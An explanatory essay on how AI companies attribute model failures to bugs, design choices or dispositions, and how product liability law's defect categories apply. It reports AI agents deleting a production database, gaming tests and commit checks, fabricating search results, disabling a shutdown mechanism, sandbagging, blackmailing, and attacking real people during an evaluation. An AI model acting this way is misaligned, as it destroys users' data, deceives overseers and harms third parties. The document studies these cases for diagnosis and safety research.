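# Errors, design choices and dispositions: how AI companies explain model failures, and what product liability law would make of them

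## Three kinds of cause and three kinds of defect

When an AI system causes harm in public, the company behind it usually publishes an explanation. Some companies report a bug or a badly chosen setting, some blame the user, and some concede that a training decision went wrong or that the model itself is prone to the harmful behavior. The choice of explanation affects what gets fixed, because engineers repair the cause they believe in, and it can also have legal consequences. In the United States, product liability law, the rules under which makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, has three categories of defect, each with a different standard.

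One event can support several of these explanations. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nine seconds later, the data and the backups on the same storage volume were gone. Crane had created the token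 to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirmed the outline of Crane's account and added that Railway later recovered the data. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

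Suppose first that the deletion was a chance slip. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation might have stopped to ask on nearly every other try. Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough runs. One with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 independent runs. No single repair removes a slip like that, so the sensible response is to limit the damage with confirmations, undo and backups kept elsewhere.

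Suppose instead that the cause was a permission. Railway's interface carried out any authenticated delete request at once, with no undo, although the same action in its dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. On this account, a different model, or a faulty script with no AI, would have done the same damage with the same token. How often the failure recurs depends on how many such tokens exist and how often anything tries to use one. The fix is easy and requires no change to the model. Railway has already made part of it by making deletions through the interface wait 48 hours too.

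The third possibility is that the model tends to take drastic shortcuts when something blocks its task. If so, similar behavior should appear fairly often at other hosts, with other tools, and around obstacles that have nothing to do with databases. Railway's delay would not stop an agent from overwriting a colleague's code somewhere else. The remedy would have to be training, or restrictions everywhere the model works.

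Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports rerunning the agent from the same starting point, so we can't tell from their accounts how often the failure would recur. They offer only weaker evidence of its cause. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, which fits a slip or a gap in its information, and that it had acted on its own to "fix" the mismatch, which fits a tendency. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works does not always match the process behind its actions. An explanation that a model produces afterwards, on request, deserves even less weight. Abdelwahab attributes the failure in one post both to the permission that Railway repaired and to a general tendency of agents to drift from their instructions and keep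 going after an error, but he supports only the first explanation with specifics.

### How a language model is made and served

Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model can earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly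 come from techniques applied after pretraining, so choices about rewards now matter more.

To serve the finished model, a company copies the weights onto many machines. Serving software places a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user's words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. An agent also needs a harness, which is software that reads the model's output, runs the commands in it with whatever permissions the harness has, and feeds the results back to the model.

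### The kinds of cause

A *random error* is a failure that occurs only some of the time when the same situation repeats. Sampling is an obvious source, though not the only one.

A *capability error* is a failure that happens because the model lacks the skill or information to do what it was meant to do. It can be random or happen every time. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a mass deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. An agent that does not understand junctions might make that error whenever it encounters one, even if it has no general tendency to delete files.

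A *design choice* is a decision by the developer that made the failure likely, such as a reward signal, a prompt, a default or a permission. An *operational failure* is a fault in the software, settings, permissions or procedures around the model, not in the model. The two can overlap. Railway built its interface to obey any valid token immediately, which was a design choice, though the host made it rather than the model's developer. A powerful token left in a forgotten file is an operational failure.

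A *disposition* is a trained model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. Many dispositions are harmless. A *misaligned disposition* is one to act against what the developer or user intends, in ways that a lack of skill or information does not fully explain.

The difference between a capability and a disposition can be put mathematically. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

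P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Tendencies (the paper's word is propensities) behave differently, since a model can have too little or too much of one. So the authors give each task a lower limit L and an upper limit U, let θ stand for the strength of the tendency, and multiply two curves:

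P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

The first curve lowers success when the tendency is too weak, and the second lowers it when the tendency is too strong. The factor A scales the peak up to 1. If U goes to infinity, no tendency is too strong, so the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability formula.

One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both get less on average than the second option pays, even if their arithmetic is perfect. An agent's readiness to act without asking plausibly works the same way, since an agent with too little stops at every password error and one with too much deletes storage volumes.

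Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families toward one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without knowing. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted behavior on held-back tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. This is decent evidence that dispositions are measurable and distinct from skill, but weaker evidence about agents doing real work, because the tendencies were induced by prompts and the main question sets were designed to be easy, with three options per question. European regulators already make a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires them to consider a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its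 capabilities.

### Where, how often, and with what information

In public statements, companies tend to answer three questions with one word, although answering one does not settle the other two. "Bug" places the cause in software and suggests that a patch fixed the problem. "Mistake" suggests that the model did not know better, and readers can easily take it to mean that the failure was also a one-off.

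The first question is whether the cause lay in the weights, the prompt, the serving software, the surroundings or the people involved. The second is whether the failure recurs. A bad line in a system prompt can produce the same odd behavior thousands of times with nothing wrong in the weights, while a real disposition may appear in only a fraction of runs. Recurrence therefore narrows the possible causes without identifying the actual one, and investigators need further tests to tell a repeated capability error from a disposition.

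The last question is whether the model had the information to know better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, uses this question to separate two areas of risk. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its output will cause harm the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper defines "knowingly" broadly, to include an instinctive bias and even cases where training has taught a model that a harmful action is good. For mistakes, it lists better capabilities, automatic checks on actions, gradual rollout and keeping AI away from extreme stakes as remedies. For misalignment, it proposes first better oversight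 in training, then monitoring and access limits that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

The PocketOS agent falls between these. It wrote that it did not know the volume held live data, and that it had neither checked nor read Railway's documentation. This counts as ignorance if "information" means only what was already in the model's context, and as recklessness if it also includes what the model could easily have looked up.

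It also depends on what the model was supposed to do. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a bad outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because almost any harm looks "unintended" in retrospect. The standard has to exist beforehand, much as negligence law judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time. PocketOS had written rules, and the agent quoted two of them afterwards. One was never to guess, and the agent said it had broken that rule. The other forbade destructive commands in *git*, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. An engineer would surely have understood that deleting a storage volume through a web interface breaks the spirit of the git rule, but the wording does not cover it.

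### Several causes at once

These explanations are compatible. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation crash investigation and treat an incident as a chain with three types of link. System factors are choices in development, such as training feedback, system prompts and harness code. Contextual factors are conditions in the particular deployment, such as an overpowered tool or misleading information. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, chose or did, and the term does not imply a humanlike mind. At PocketOS, the chain might have begun with training that made the model too ready to act, continued with a stray token and an interface without undo, and ended with a false assumption about which data the volume held. Breaking any one of these links would probably have saved the customers' bookings.

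The paper concedes that some factors fit more than one category, and it advises analysts to use whichever best helps them find a fix. That is good advice for engineers, but when the company at fault does the analysis, it can use the same freedom to pick the category that costs it least.

Dispositions and design choices are especially hard to separate, because a disposition usually results from design choices in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear and harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI found that its optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality tended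 to score answers with creature words higher. Although OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, probably in part because some of the models' own outputs went back into later training data.

OpenAI reports no comparison between otherwise identical models with and without the reward, so the diagnosis rests on the audit and the pattern of spread, which together are fairly persuasive. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of the creatures, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back. The instruction changed what users saw but not the model's weights. It was true both that the model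 had a habit of mentioning goblins and that OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing, but engineers needed the second explanation to know what to change in the next model.

### The three defects

American lawyers classify product failures using a scheme from the products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its restatements aren't binding until a court adopts them. Courts have widely adopted this scheme, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law textbook chapter that reprints it. Section 2, which dates from 1998, defines the categories of defect as of the time of sale or distribution.

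A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in making and selling it. A soda bottle with a hairline crack bursts in a shopper's hand, while the rest of the batch is sound. The shopper need not prove that the bottler was careless. (All copies of a model normally share the same weights, which makes the bottle an awkward comparison for a model's chance slip.)

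A design defect is present in every unit. A product has one when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. An example is a car so tall and narrow that it rolls over in ordinary turns. Every car matches the blueprint, so the dispute is whether the maker should have chosen a wider design.

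A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them. For example, a well-made drug that works but is dangerous with alcohol has a warning defect if it is sold without a warning label.

The category of defect decides what the injured person has to prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a case in CALI's chapter, the rear axle of a nearly new pickup truck came loose, and the driver and Ford disputed whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires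 proof of a safer alternative. The court added that a product's failure is not generally enough by itself, and that the plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes.

States also differ over how to judge a design. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes two main tests. Under the risk–utility test, a court asks whether a reasonable manufacturer, with the knowledge it had or should have had, could have made the product safer without ruining its usefulness or making it unaffordable. Under the consumer-expectations test, it asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Some states combine the two.

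## How investigators tell a mistake from a disposition

The simplest test of an agent that has done something alarming is to rerun it many times in the same situation. If an agent misbehaves in 13% of runs, ten clean reruns prove little, because they would happen by luck about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Thirty clean reruns would happen by luck less than 2% of the time.

### Measuring how consistent the failures are

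Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn reruns into a measurement. They start from a standard result in statistics, which splits a predictor's expected error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model on the same task repeatedly. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the model fails the same way every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variance.

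Suppose a coding task has one automatic test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the correct score is 1. An agent that passes 60% of the time has an average score of 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.40, because it misses by 1 in four runs out of ten. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so variance makes up 60% of the error. For an agent that passes only 5% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.95, of which 0.9025 is squared bias and 0.0475, or 5%, is variance.

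60% and 5% each appear twice because error-incoherence on a single pass/fail test equals the success rate. For any pass rate p, the error 1 − p is the sum of (1 − p)² and the variance p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is p. The measure becomes informative when an investigator combines many tests. An agent that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%, while one that always passes half the tests and always fails the others has an error-incoherence of 0, although their overall success rates are the same.

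The paper covers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. For the software problems, they applied the squared-error formula above to every unit test. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula that compares probability distributions.

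The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones, even though both groups were about equally accurate. Model size had a more mixed effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

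As theory predicts, averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced variance in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged. This held up to the largest group tested, 32, and the bias did not change. An agent working on live systems can rarely use this method, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. That conclusion depends on interpreting bias as misalignment, and this interpretation is doubtful. The agent that passes 5% of the time may simply be bad at the task. A model that has learned a piece of chemistry wrongly will pick the same wrong answer in nearly every run, so the formula will give a large bias even though the model has no worrying goal.

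The paper divides bias into two components: the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. If so, most of the bias they measured on science and coding was probably ordinary lack of skill. They also worry that where developers specify a reward badly, the second gap would account for most of the bias as models improve, because better models follow the objective more closely. OpenAI's goblins came from a gap of the second kind. The evidence that long tasks produce scattered failures is good, but it comes from settings where the right answer was also the rewarded one.

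It is no safer to infer from high variance that a failure was a harmless accident, because a real disposition that shows itself only occasionally will look like noise. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 13% of runs, for the same reason each time. If proper conduct scores 1 and a violation scores 0, its error of 0.13 divides into 0.0169 of squared bias and 0.1131 of variance, so the formula attributes 87% of the failure to inconsistency.

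### Model forensics

Finding the reason takes a different kind of work, which researchers advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda call model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post arguing for this work, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and thought it was speeding up the system, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and costlier controls.

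The post adopts Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes but defines misalignment more narrowly, counting an action as misaligned only if the system knew that it violated the user's intent. A test for that knowledge could easily miss the instinctive biases that the original definition includes.

Investigators begin by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They treat it as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. They can then resample it, regenerating the text from different points to find where the outcome changes. On a long agent log, this works like a binary search. Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion, and found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail.

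Investigators get most of their evidence by changing one feature of the situation and running the agent again. *Why did my model do that*, an earlier set of case studies by the same group, shows how much care this takes. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, which confirmed that the model was reacting to that material.

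Removing only the ethically charged content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. But ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, and it can't have been the only one, since the model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board but in 23% when it went to a regulator. Swapping Myanmar for Sweden had no effect at first, but after the researchers had removed several other reasons, the same swap lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. An investigator who tested each feature only on its own would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

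### A programmer that avoids work

The group's most detailed published diagnosis is of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same family. It appears in *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that investigates six agent environments. The warning-shot post describes the simplest experiments.

The model's small programming job was to set up a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data, to run before every commit (a saved change to the code), and then to add a marker file and commit it. The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. The model could fix all the errors or get its commit through with a workaround that broke its instructions. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work and rationalizations that its own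 approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the job. If it was avoiding effort, workarounds should have become steadily rarer as the number of type errors fell, and they did. If it wrongly believed that it ought to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation as if somebody else were doing the job, but it never did. Together, these results from quite different experiments support effort avoidance more convincingly than either would alone.

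They then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so the researchers let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. If the model was hiding the workaround, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but the researchers never saw this.

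The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they added that they could easily be wrong. The model might have suspected a test, failed to understand that the review was a chance to hide anything, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. A failed prediction is weak evidence unless the same test has caught a model that really was covering something up.

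The conclusion also depends on how misalignment is defined. If a model can be misaligned without knowingly disobeying, then a stable habit of skipping requested work to save effort counts as a mildly misaligned disposition. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the old type errors are a contextual factor, and the choice of a workaround is a cognitive error. The training that produced the habit is a system factor, which none of these experiments examines and only the developer can do much to change.

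### Ordinary explanations for alarming behavior

Investigators have good reason to be skeptical of dramatic interpretations. The warning-shot post lists ten cases in which concerning behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic, which looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic traced the behavior to training in which the model had learned to ignore prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The model had mistaken the planted claims for such an attack. On this explanation, it was not protecting Anthropic, but a user would still have received made-up results.

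In another case, models working through math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the instructions gave shutdown priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

A third example is still disputed. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a math test after reading documentation about what would happen to a model that scored too well. *Why did my model do that* attributes this almost entirely to confusion, since the models could read the documentation as an instruction to underperform. A commenter on the post rejected that explanation for o3 and pointed to more detailed experiments, including tests of the model's sensitivity to consequences.

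Several of these diagnoses rest on the argument that a behavior came from confusion if a clearer instruction removed it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this argument. The researchers gave seven models coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and also that the work would be accepted when all tests passed. Five models cheated to satisfy the tests, in 88% of runs overall. After the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement came first, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

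The ambiguity was clearly necessary for the cheating. But the other two models, both versions of Claude, had followed the specification without being told to, so the original wording did not make cheating inevitable. The other five repeatedly resolved the unclear instruction in favor of the measurable goal. That is a disposition too, even if adding one sentence suppresses it. A developer who can write that sentence in advance can prevent the cheating, but the models may behave the same way when they meet another ambiguous instruction that nobody has thought to clarify.

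To establish a disposition, investigators have to look beyond the original incident. *Why do models task game* does this for models that earn credit for a task in ways the user would not want. The researchers found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behavior varied with what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points, which would not happen if the behavior were a crude habit. Changing the setting can also narrow a diagnosis. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously at puzzles, and instructions did little to stop it, but most of the cheating stopped when the researchers had it play against a human.

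### Knowledge that does not change behavior

The distinction between mistake and misalignment is based on the assumption that a system either knows or does not know that it is doing harm. An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, casts doubt on that assumption. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas", so the obvious benign explanation was that it believed they were simulated.

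In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with a careful version of the one-change method. When an agent's log grows too long, software condenses it into a summary from which the agent continues. They produced such a summary from the point just before the malicious change, then made edited versions with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They resumed the task from each edited version for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

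After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the investigators observed. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

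Järviniemi and colleagues favor "motivated reasoning" as the explanation for this, meaning that the model looks for a justification to continue. Simple ignorance can't explain it, because the model had the evidence and could draw the right conclusion from it when asked. Mythos 5 often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All of the clearly invalid arguments the investigators found pointed toward the maintainer being simulated, whereas honest confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

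Even so, a model's answer to a direct question does not prove that the same knowledge was active during the attack. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The investigators suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but say that testing this would require detailed information about the training. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence in just three models that what the model said differed from what it did. The warning-shot post similarly warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one part of its circuitry driving an action while another represents it as wrong.

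The Mythos 5 incident fits poorly with the prediction that failures on long tasks will mostly be scattered. Many steps into a difficult task, the model did the same wrong thing in every run until the investigators forbade it. The incident shows that long tasks can produce very consistent failures, though one case does not overturn a trend measured over thousands of questions.

### Suspicious models and incomplete records

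A replay is a kind of test, and models increasingly notice tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiments because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the investigators think this may be partly because it realized more often that somebody might be checking its alignment. Suspicion can also push the other way, since a model that believes nothing is real has less reason to hold back. (In a replay the belief is correct, which makes it harder still to judge.)

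*Why did my model do that* distinguishes two forms of suspicion. A model may notice only that a situation looks artificial, or it may work out what the researchers are measuring and change its behavior accordingly. The second is much worse for an investigation. In the whistleblowing study, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test, which suggests the milder form. This comparison can detect only suspicion that the model writes down. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real deployment. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concedes that it is still hard to reliably find the most concerning behavior before release.

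Many incidents can't be replayed. An investigator needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live websites or other outside services, nobody can restore the situation exactly. A program can generate plausible responses in place of those services, but this makes the replay more artificial. The work is also slow, so a company can investigate only a few of the alerts its monitoring produces.

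The hardest problem, which even perfect records would not solve, is that several motives can produce the same action, and some of them may not resemble human motives. Few people would have guessed that a model was inventing search results because it thought it was under attack. A capable model that was working against its developer would presumably act where an innocent explanation was available, so the most serious cases may be the hardest to prove. Because *Model Incrimination* has no independent record of why a model acted, its standard of proof is agreement among experiments that don't share the same weaknesses.

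Experiments like these require access that outsiders seldom have. The UK institute had run the evaluation itself and held the logs. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. The institute is also sharing the transcripts for a separate review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

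## Anthropic's serving faults: when the model was not the cause

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Outsiders could see only the models' answers, which vary in quality even when everything works. The complaints had a basis, though Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted at the time that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, traces the decline to three faults in the software and settings that deliver Claude to its users.

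In answer to similar complaints in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic ruled out such faults. He wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, that the model file never changes and that every server runs exactly the same software. By 2025 Anthropic was selling access to Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It was serving Claude on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs), each with its own optimizations, so an unchanged model file could still give different answers.

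### Wrong servers, stray characters and a missing word

The routing fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending some ordinary, shorter requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

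About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while another noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affecting under 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

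Anthropic does not explain why servers built for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. In an online discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one reader guessed that those servers save memory by compressing or discarding part of what the model has read. If so, sending short inputs to those servers was a bug, but the answers got worse because of a memory-saving method that Anthropic had deliberately chosen for long inputs.

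The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A feature meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It does not say what share of requests this fault affected.

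The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, had a bug that affected how the serving software chose tokens. Before drawing each token, the software ranks the candidates and keeps only the most likely ones, enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.99. Ranking is slow because the model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the leading candidates quickly but may make errors among the unlikely ones. The bug sometimes made this shortcut return completely wrong results, and could even drop the most likely token.

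Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the ranking omits "Paris", the software has to choose from the words that share the other 3%. The user then gets a wrong answer even though the model's weights gave the right one the highest probability.

An earlier workaround had hidden the bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token even at a temperature of zero, when it should always choose that token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added the workaround to deal with this. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed new code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed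 the bug in the shortcut.

Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and reversed the change on September 4. It reversed it for Opus 3 on September 12, after users described matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact ranking, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic again does not say what share of requests was affected.

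### Telling the faults from bad luck

Small faults are hard to detect in test scores. If Claude solved 80% of a benchmark's problems on a healthy server and 60% on a faulty one, sending 0.8% of requests to the faulty server would lower the average score by 0.16 percentage points. With 500 problems, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Even if 16% of requests went to the faulty server, the score would fall by only 3.2 points, and chance would produce a drop at least that large in about 4% of tests.

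Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' reports were also hard to interpret, because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to a routine load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

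The compiler fault was especially hard to find. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The error was random but had an operational cause, and engineers could not have traced it to the code by rerunning prompts alone.

There is good evidence that the faults were bugs. Anthropic ties each one to a dated change and describes how it reversed or corrected the change. Customers using the same models through Bedrock and Vertex AI were not affected by the corrupted output or the compiler fault, which would be strange if the weights were responsible. Anthropic also published code that reproduces the error in the ranking shortcut. The code gives correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU, which isolates the cause much as changing one variable in an experiment would. These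 faults resemble manufacturing defects because users received something other than what Anthropic had designed.

Anthropic published a test for the compiler bug, but it offers no comparable demonstration for the other two faults and no quality scores from before and after the repairs. An operational diagnosis can also be incomplete, as Anthropic found with its 2026 security incidents, which it later attributed to misalignment. And a reproducible bug doesn't prove that the engineering was good. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), pointed out that the compiler test prints its results instead of checking them automatically, as a proper unit test would.

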